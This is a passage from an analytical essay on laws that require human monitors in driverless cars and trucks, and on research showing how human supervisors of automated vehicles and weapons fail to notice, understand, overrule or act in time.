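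Ministers must also write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Safety is therefore the main test, and the law relies on humans to handle breakdowns and handovers. Local taxi licensing authorities could in effect ban robotaxi services that resemble taxis, because those services need their consent. The government plans to implement the full act in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot passenger services before then.

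### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and the vehicle must record safety data. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring its performance after sale. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they can apply to vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals.

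The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected it to take effect within about a month of its adoption, but *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, quotes a UN official who expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible, because regulations under the main agreement normally take effect only after about six months. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185.

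Countries adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to accept each other's approvals.

Approval covers the vehicle. It does not oblige a country to let people use that vehicle without a human inside, which remains a matter for national traffic law. Current national and local rules vary widely:

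| Human required | Example | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars not admitted | India | Refusal by the roads minister, who repeated it in 2023 |
| A person in the driver's seat | New York | Applies to tests |
| A person in the driver's seat | Washington, D.C. | Applies to tests; a bill would relax it |
| A person in the driver's seat | Minneapolis | The council passed it and the mayor vetoed it |
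| A person at a distance | Germany | In force since 2021 |
| A person at a distance | California | In force, with further duties from July 2028 |
| Nobody assigned to the vehicle | Texas | In force since 2017 |

### Refusing to admit driverless cars

India is the clearest example of a government refusing to allow driverless cars. Nitin Gadkari, its minister for roads, said in 2017 that the government would not allow them because a country with high unemployment should not adopt a technology that takes people's jobs. He repeated the refusal in December 2023, saying that seven to eight million drivers could lose their jobs.

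Gadkari announced this policy as a minister, and a successor could drop it without repealing a ban. But his objection to driverless cars gets stronger as they improve, because better cars can replace more drivers, whereas the case for excluding them as dangerous gets weaker.

### A human in the driver's seat

An ordinary traffic law in New York has long required drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel while the vehicle is moving, which is impossible in a car without a driver. A 2017 law exempted tests of autonomous vehicles if a licensed person sits in the driver's seat. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial robotaxi services outside New York City. She withdrew the plan the following month because it lacked support in the legislature.

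Washington, D.C., also requires a person behind the wheel during tests. According to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*, a revised bill by Councilmember Charles Allen would allow driverless tests and then limited passenger services by 2028, with at most 800 vehicles across all companies. Allen argues for the bill on safety grounds, especially for pedestrians, while unions fear for drivers' jobs. His compromise would give rideshare drivers the right to organise.

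In 2026, Minneapolis tried to create a rule to stop a service that was about to open. Neither of the other two places created its rule for that purpose, so Minneapolis is the best test of whether requiring a human monitor differs from banning the car.

### The Minneapolis ordinance

Waymo brought its cars to Minneapolis in November 2025 and spent the following months testing them and mapping the streets. The state legislature failed to agree on any rules for robotaxis, so city council members wrote their own ordinance, called Workers Drive Minneapolis.

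The vetoed Minneapolis regulation would have required robotaxi companies to obtain a city licence and put a human monitor in every vehicle. The monitor would have needed a driver's licence and immediate access to "steering, braking, and acceleration", and the company would have had to pay them at least the minimum wage (FOX 9, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*, 2026). In practice, the monitor would have sat in the driver's seat while the car drove itself. The rule was due to start in October 2027 and would have made Minneapolis the first American city with such a requirement for robotaxis.

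CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares* reports that Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, cited public safety and the jobs of immigrant drivers as reasons for it. Jobs dominated the debate. A Minnesota Star Tribune article that appeared in Mass Transit's *MN* reports her estimate that robotaxis could affect nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers in the city. Maurice Washington, who had driven for 12 years, asked the council not to leave drivers dependent on the state.

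Waymo called the proposal "a de facto ban" and said none of the 15 cities where it operated had a similar law. Wonsley denied that it was a ban and called it a starting point that would keep competition fair between robotaxis and ordinary rideshare companies. Opponents on the council objected that the proposal's authors would not wait for a full research report.

The council passed the ordinance 7 to 6 on 1 October 2026, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it the next day. In his veto letter, quoted in CBS News' *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*, he called it a "back door ban" and wrote that a monitor would cancel out the benefits for riders who prefer a car with no driver. Disabled residents had told the council that drivers cancelled their rides because of a wheelchair or service animal, and others had raised the risk of assault. Frey added that the ordinance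 failed to address practical matters he wanted the city to regulate, including emergency response, insurance, liability and privacy.

The Minneapolis City Council needed nine votes to override the mayor's veto. On 15 October it got seven, with five against, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*. Wonsley had said the day before that if the override failed, she would bring another resolution about rideshare workers' jobs. Neighbouring St Paul had just ordered a study instead of regulating the vehicles, and its council president did not rule out requiring monitors later, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*.

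A rough calculation shows why Frey and Waymo called the requirement a ban. If a robotaxi works 16 hours a day, every day, and a monitor costs $16 an hour, monitoring that one car would cost about $93,000 a year. If one remote monitor could oversee 30 cars at the same wage, the cost would fall to about $3,100 per car. These figures are hypothetical and leave out other employment costs, but the difference is large. A company with a monitor in each car pays for both the automated driving system and the monitor, while a competitor running conventional taxis pays only for a driver.

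Wonsley was right that the ordinance did not ban autonomous vehicles. Waymo could have kept running cars with human monitors, as companies do in tests. But the level playing field she wanted would have removed the main commercial reason to run a robotaxi service, which was an advantage for someone who wanted to protect drivers' jobs.

The ordinance would have done less to keep humans in charge of moral decisions, because even with a human monitor on board, the car would still have chosen when to brake and whether to swerve. It would have avoided artificial moral agents more reliably by causing robotaxis to leave the city than by having people supervise them.

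The ordinance also applied only to vehicles that carry the public, so it would not have required a monitor in a resident's private driverless car. That exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect taxi and rideshare drivers, but not if the objection is to a machine deciding whom to endanger.

### Heavy trucks

California's legislature has twice tried to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks. A 2023 bill by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry would have required a trained human safety operator in any autonomous vehicle weighing 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more on public roads. It passed by wide margins with the support of the Teamsters union, which represents truck drivers. Supporters argued that a large truck can do far more damage than a car, and that driverless trucks would put many people out of work.

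Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2023. He wrote that it was unnecessary because the Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate the trucks. He also asked the state's labour agency to recommend ways to manage their effect on jobs. A year later, he vetoed a similar bill.

After the vetoes, the department's own regulations still kept automated vehicles above the same weight limit off California's roads. In 2025 the department proposed new rules that would allow them in stages. Regulators could not have removed the bills' human operator requirement on their own, so the vetoes left them free to decide whether to require one.

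Conflict over driverless trucks has continued elsewhere. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, describes public wariness and litigation as the trucks move from testing to regular use. Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* reports that the Pennsylvania House voted to have a commission study the effects of driverless vehicles on safety, jobs and infrastructure, with advice from commercial drivers and unions. Pennsylvania has about 362,000 trucking jobs.

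### A human at a distance

California lets robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat but gives remote staff several duties. Some of these staff give *remote assistance*, advising a vehicle that keeps driving itself, while *remote drivers* control the vehicle from a distance. Since July 2026, a human must answer each company's emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and emergency workers near a car must be able to talk to a remote operator through it.

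Senate Bill 1246, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds to these duties from 1 July 2028. The official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

- **Remote drivers** must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California for that type of vehicle.
- **Remote staffing** must be sufficient for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions.
- **Local incident technicians** must set out immediately after a crash or similar incident, or when emergency services ask for them.
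- **Fleetwide failures** oblige the company to tell local authorities where its vehicles are and what state they are in.

The technicians must be able to move a vehicle by hand or tow it, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). A city can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes.

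Senator Dave Cortese wrote SB 1246 to protect emergency access after driverless cars had obstructed first responders. In his office's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, he said that a human being must be there to respond when something goes wrong. The service workers' union SEIU California sponsored the bill, and police and firefighters' organisations supported it.

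Senator Dave Cortese's earlier version of the bill was considerably stricter. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from his office, said the bill would stop one person from monitoring dozens of vehicles and would get a technician to first responders within 10 minutes. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, said the bill required at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. It objected that this ratio treated people who drive a car the same as people who only advise it, and that it was unrelated to how often cars need help.

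The objection is a good one, because a fleet that needs help once a week requires fewer staff than one that needs it every hour. The final law replaces the ratio with a requirement for enough capacity to handle the busiest moment, and leaves the state to issue guidelines on reasonable response times. In the Minneapolis example, a ratio of one to three would have cost about $31,000 a year per car, a third of the cost of a human monitor. A high enough staffing ratio can therefore come close to a prohibition too.

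The new law requires remote drivers to be in the United States, but this requirement does not seem to cover remote staff who only advise the cars. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* notes that Waymo's cars sometimes get guidance from remote staff in other countries.

Most of these rules concern what happens once a car has stopped, crashed or blocked the road. They ensure that someone can clear the way for an ambulance, but they do not require a human to approve the car's decisions leading up to that point. German law comes closer to human control because a human supervisor decides whether the car may break a traffic rule.

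### No human assigned to the vehicle

Texas has allowed vehicles without a human driver since 2017. When an automated driving system is engaged, state law treats the system as licensed to drive and its owner as the operator for traffic offences. Commercial companies have needed state authorisation since 2026, but nobody has to sit in the car.

The Texas law doesn't require a human to control the car, but it holds the owner responsible if the car runs a red light, even if the owner is a thousand miles away. Bryson's argument about responsibility would allow this arrangement. The Texas legislature also barred cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles, so Austin could not pass an ordinance like the one in Minneapolis.

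### Federal preemption

Congress could override state laws on driverless vehicles, as Texas overrode the laws of its cities. *Preemption* is the displacement of state or local law by national law. In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates vehicle construction and performance, while states license drivers and write traffic rules. Driverless cars make this division unclear. A law that requires a human monitor looks like a rule about drivers, but a manufacturer could argue that it regulates the vehicle, because the system does the driving.

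The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill by the Ohio Republican Bob Latta, would create national standards for automated vehicles. Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* reported that the standards would override state restrictions. Latta argued that the bill would improve safety, encourage innovation and help the United States compete with China. Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, replied that companies still did not have to report enough safety data to justify operating across the country.

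The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 in the Commerce, Manufacturing and Trade Subcommittee on 10 February 2026, as Land Line's *Truckers’ right to repair, AVs on lawmakers’ radar* (2026) shows. Fox News attributed the vote to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee, but that committee has more than 50 members, so a total of 23 votes fits a subcommittee better. By June, the parties on the full committee still had not agreed on the bill.

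The BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill, contains separate rules for trucks and buses. Another Holland & Knight analysis, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Mondaq, 2026), describes them. Its headline is wrong, because only the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee had approved the bill, by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May.

The bill would require a human operator on board trucks carrying hazardous materials that need warning placards, and on board vehicles that mainly carry children, such as school buses. An SAE Level 3 truck would need a person in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Other driverless trucks could run with no one on board if their makers showed, with documented evidence, that they were at least as safe as trucks with human drivers.

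Remote drivers and people ready to take over would need the same licences as ordinary truck drivers. Their time monitoring a truck would count towards the legal limit on driving hours. A committee of industry, union and safety representatives would recommend how many trucks one person could safely look after.

The bill would apply existing preemption rules for truck safety to automated trucks. Under those rules, the Department of Transportation can review a state requirement that is stricter than the federal one. The department can stop the state from enforcing the requirement if it has no safety benefit, conflicts with federal rules or places an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. A state that wanted an operator in every heavy truck would therefore have to defend the rule on safety grounds, not just as a way to save drivers' jobs.

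The House never voted on the bill. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), Congress will probably extend the current transport law beyond 11 December and leave a long-term bill to the next Congress, which meets on 3 January 2027. Neither the SELF DRIVE Act nor the BUILD America 250 Act is law, and both will lapse if this Congress ends without passing them. The truck rules may well return, because Rick Larsen, the Democrat who helped bring the bill through committee, is expected to chair that committee.

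Federal regulators could weaken local rules without waiting for Congress. In June 2026, the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A city that required a human monitor to have immediate access to a brake pedal would then exclude cars built without one, and their manufacturers would have a stronger argument that the city was regulating vehicle design.

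### The reasons lawmakers give

Lawmakers publicly debate these rules in terms of safety, jobs, emergency access, competition and the needs of disabled passengers. None of the sponsors named here argued that a human must stay in the vehicle because a machine should not make moral decisions. Germany's legislature came closest to addressing this, but it allowed the cars and set rules in advance for what they should do in unavoidable crashes.

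The scope of the rules also suggests that they address physical danger rather than machines making life-and-death choices. California's vetoed truck bills set a threshold of 10,001 pounds, though a lighter car could also have to choose which of two people to hit. The BUILD America 250 Act singles out vehicles carrying hazardous loads or children, where a crash could do exceptional harm, but would let a truck carrying furniture drive through a crowded city with no one aboard. These limits are reasonable for safety laws, but a legislature that objected to machines making such choices would have little reason to exempt lighter vehicles.

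A rule adopted for other reasons can still keep AMAs off the road, as India's refusal does. But its supporters may abandon it once they get what they wanted in another way. If Minneapolis found another way to protect its rideshare drivers, much of the support for requiring a monitor in every robotaxi would probably disappear.

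## How well humans supervise automated systems

A law can require a licensed person in a robotaxi or an officer at the controls of a missile battery, but that person may still not make the decisions that matter. To overrule a machine, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what the machine is doing, decide whether to step in, and act before the harm occurs. If the supervisor fails at any of these steps, the machine in effect makes the decision alone.

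In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to deal with abnormal conditions, which are the hardest part of the work. The operator also gets out of practice, because the machine does everything routine. And if a company installed the machine because it does the job better than a person, the operator has to check a machine that is better at the job than they are.

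### Noticing a problem

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the few times it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*, and it affects even people who are trying hard.

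A car that drives itself well gives its supervisor very little to do, so it also tempts them to do something else. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Uber was testing a Volvo fitted with its own automated driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to monitor it. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the car and the operator did in the last six seconds:

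| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
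| About 1 | Still suppresses braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of Herzberg's earlier movements, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. They had suppressed emergency braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car did not alert her when the suppression began.

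The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. Vasquez's phone was streaming a video throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where Herzberg later died.

This was an extreme lapse, but NTSB investigators also called it a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. They concluded from earlier research that humans are "very poor" at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

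Better machines therefore make the supervisor's job harder. In 2011, Google's test cars needed a human to intervene about once every 1,000 miles. At an average of 30 mph, a co-pilot would wait about 33 hours between interventions. If the cars improved a hundredfold, the wait would grow to more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work.

A more reliable machine can be safer overall even if its supervisor becomes less attentive. Suppose a self-driving car fails once every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 1% of the failures. The supervisor then misses one failure every 100,000 miles. If the car becomes ten times as reliable but the supervisor, now bored, misses half of its failures, one is missed every 20,000 miles, which is five times worse. If the car becomes a hundred times as reliable and the supervisor still misses half, one is missed every 200,000 miles, half as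 often as at the start. These figures are invented, but they illustrate what Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist, calls the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation in *Patriot Wars*. Past that middle ground, the car is safer than it was at the start, but mostly because of the automation, so the human no longer makes many of the decisions.

### Understanding what the machine is doing

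Even an attentive supervisor may know only what the machine displays. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, tracks objects by radar and classifies them as aircraft or types of missile. Crews can switch it between a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot (human in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop).

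During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the pilots. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

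Humans formally made this decision, but nearly everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to be checking. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. They also lacked the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

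That training suited a war with many incoming missiles and few friendly aircraft, but in Iraq the reverse was true. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. If a computer recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would raise about eight false alarms, nearly half of its total. A crew that knew only that the computer was almost always right could not tell how often its alarms were wrong.

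Patriot officers had also lost some of the skills they needed to question the computer, as Bainbridge would have predicted. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that twelve years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had let some of the officers' skills in keeping track of other aircraft "atrophy".

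The second shootdown happened after commanders had tried to strengthen human control. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before any missile was fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion-level officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, and it shot down a US Navy F-18 instead.

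So the safeguard contributed to the accident, because a human action meant to preserve a choice removed it. The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific authorisation. That gave the decision to people who could see more of the airspace, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request authorisation. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

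### Deciding whether to overrule it

Supervisors who understand a machine's output may still accept it when other evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency called *automation bias*. They may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow its advice when their instruments contradict it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some students in a flight simulation a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag events that the instruments showed clearly, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments.

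Deferring to a machine can be the right choice, however. If a machine is right in 95% of cases and a person working alone in 85%, a person who overrules the machine whenever they disagree will make the results worse. Human review improves on the machine only if the reviewer has information the machine lacks or can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Neither is possible if the machine uses more information than a person could check.

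In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident they were in their own ability and how the adviser's competence was described.

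The participants were members of the public whose mistakes had no deadly consequences, so the results may not apply to trained officers. Still, the results suggest that a short introduction to AI could be the wrong amount of training for a supervisor. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not test whether a course would change anyone's behaviour.

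The most serious allegations about human checks on AI concern Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to mark people as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer, who described his role as a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male.

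The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and its own directives. The officers described what happened in practice, while much of the military's reply described its rules, so both accounts could be partly true. Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement without records of what analysts looked at and for how long.

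At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of work. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 names would be wrong, and quickly confirming that each person is male would catch few of them. But because a person approved each strike, Lavender would not count as an autonomous weapon or an artificial moral agent (AMA), even if the officers did little more than press a button for each name, as Asaro feared.

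### Acting in time

A supervisor may make the right decision but act too late. For cars, researchers measure the *takeover time*, the time from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to resume control.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers. They put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph, sometimes with a distracting task, and asked them to take over at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and about 800 metres in the longest. The drivers could take their time, so their slowest times were longer than they would be in an emergency. But they also had far more practice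 than someone who has to take over once a month.

The largest review, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and included emergencies. The average takeover time across experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over.

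At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 150 metres during a five-second takeover, before the driver begins to brake. Suppose a lorry has stopped 120 metres ahead when the car alerts the driver to take over, and the car keeps its speed until the driver responds. A driver who takes five seconds hits the lorry at full speed. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds travels 82 metres before braking at 8 metres per second squared, and hits the lorry at about 61 km/h. If the car had immediately braked at the same rate by itself, it would have stopped within about 56 metres.

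Real drivers are probably slower than these averages suggest. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and most participants went through several takeovers in one experiment. Zhang and colleagues also found that times varied most between drivers in conditions with slow averages, and a safe system has to allow for the slow drivers. One earlier review they describe judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while another considered ten seconds adequate. At 30 metres per second, a car must predict the problem 300 metres ahead to give a ten-second warning. It can do that for a motorway exit but not for a child who runs into the road.

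Takeover time also measures only when a driver acts, not whether the action was sensible. A startled driver may grab the wheel quickly and swerve into another car. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore uses a simulator to examine reaction times alongside drivers' own ratings and objective measures of how well they took over. It relates all three to the driver's awareness of the situation and spare mental capacity. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) looks at takeovers in everyday driving rather than in a simulator.

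Weapons operators can have more time than drivers, as the Patriot crew did, but a Phalanx gun crew facing an incoming missile may have almost none.

### Blame without control

If supervisors often cannot prevent an accident, it may be unfair to blame them for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human, who had little control over what happened, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. This is almost the reverse of a responsibility gap, since the wrong person is held responsible rather than no one.

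The Tempe case fits this description only in part. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program while the television show played on another phone. One of them argued Uber made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

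Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But she would have had a few seconds if she had been watching the road, which was her job, so she deserved some of the blame. Leaving Uber out of the prosecution is harder to justify, since its managers had disabled Volvo's emergency braking, halved the crew five months earlier and rarely looked at recordings from the camera facing the operator.

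The F-18 case is a better example. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", because he did not abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned about the dangers of automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker and ten sailors died. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), the Navy also blamed the crew at first, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

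In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask and, worse, that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency that could not justify letting an algorithm decide alone can say that an official has the final word, and then blame the official when the algorithm is wrong.

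Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both. Under this approach, an army that promised to have an officer approve each target would first have to show how many wrong targets its officers reject. Weak oversight is better than none if the system will be used anyway. But if lawmakers approve a system only because they believe a human will catch its mistakes, a supervisor who cannot catch them makes things worse.

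### The tracking and tracing conditions

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offer a more constructive answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They think that a person at the controls is neither enough for human control nor always necessary. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons.
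- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Uber's car failed the tracking condition because it did not reliably avoid pedestrians away from crosswalks, although everyone involved wanted it to. The F-18 case failed the tracing condition, at least at battalion level, because the officer who gave the order was not thinking about which mode the batteries were in. Adding another inattentive monitor or another confused officer would not have fixed either problem.

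The two conditions direct attention to engineers and managers, who have months to think, and they explain why having a human present can be worthless. They are harder to use as a legal test. The designer, owner and passenger of a car may have conflicting reasons, and someone has to decide whose reasons the car should track. Both conditions can also be met to different degrees, so a regulator would need to set a threshold.

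Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control give limited help to anyone who wants to avoid artificial moral agents. A car could meet them by weighing the risks to a cyclist and a pedestrian as its designers intended, with a responsible engineer who understood how it did so. It would still be making moral judgments with nobody supervising it. The conditions show how people might keep control of such a car, but a law that adopted them would not by itself ban it.

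### Where supervision works

Human supervision has sometimes prevented disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm instead of an attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. He had minutes to think and, unlike the Patriot crew, had reasons for doubt that did not come from the system that raised the alarm.

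*Meaning-less Human Control* examines the Patriot shootdowns and three cases in which air defences destroyed airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Such cases show how supervision fails but not how often, because there is usually no crash to investigate when an operator correctly cancels an attack. The failure rate for trained military supervisors could therefore be lower than the famous accidents suggest.

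Hawley gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as examples of organisations that handle complex and dangerous work reliably. Their staff stay wary and look for small errors before they grow. He thinks Patriot crews could do better if the Army accepted that the system makes mistakes, trained crews on difficult cases instead of drills, and kept them in the job long enough to become experts. By 2017 the Army had started to teach crews to question the computer's classifications, but training was still too short, and similar errors occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

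Good design helps at each stage. Zhang and colleagues found that an audible or vibrating warning cut takeover times by about 1.4 seconds compared with a visual warning alone, although few studies had made that comparison. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) explores adaptive warning times. *Automation and Human Factors*, guidance from the World Road Association (PIARC), advises designers not to automate so much that the user gets bored, and to give the user something to think about at all times.

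Because real threats are rare, airport X-ray machines insert fake images of guns and bombs into pictures of ordinary luggage. This keeps screeners in practice and shows managers what the screeners miss. An army could test its analysts in the same way by adding names it knows to be wrong to a target list and blocking any strike on them. It could also make analysts record their own assessment before they see the machine's. Either measure would produce the evidence that Green asks for.

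After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also restored Volvo's emergency braking and let its own system brake hard even when braking could not prevent a crash. The NTSB thought the changes in staffing and monitoring began to address the problem, but they are expensive for a commercial service. In the earlier Minneapolis example, a second monitor would raise the annual cost per car from about $93,000 to $187,000. Automatic braking costs far less and does not depend on an operator staying alert.

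Supervision is most useful when the machine can safely wait for a human's answer, as a German driverless car does before it crosses a solid line, because a distracted supervisor then causes only a delay.

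## Writing the moral choices of driverless cars into law

Many driving decisions must be made before a human supervisor could respond. Instead of banning driverless cars or giving them moral judgment, lawmakers can settle the moral question in these cases beforehand and require the cars to follow the rule. Germany has tried this for unavoidable crashes.

### The German Ethics Commission

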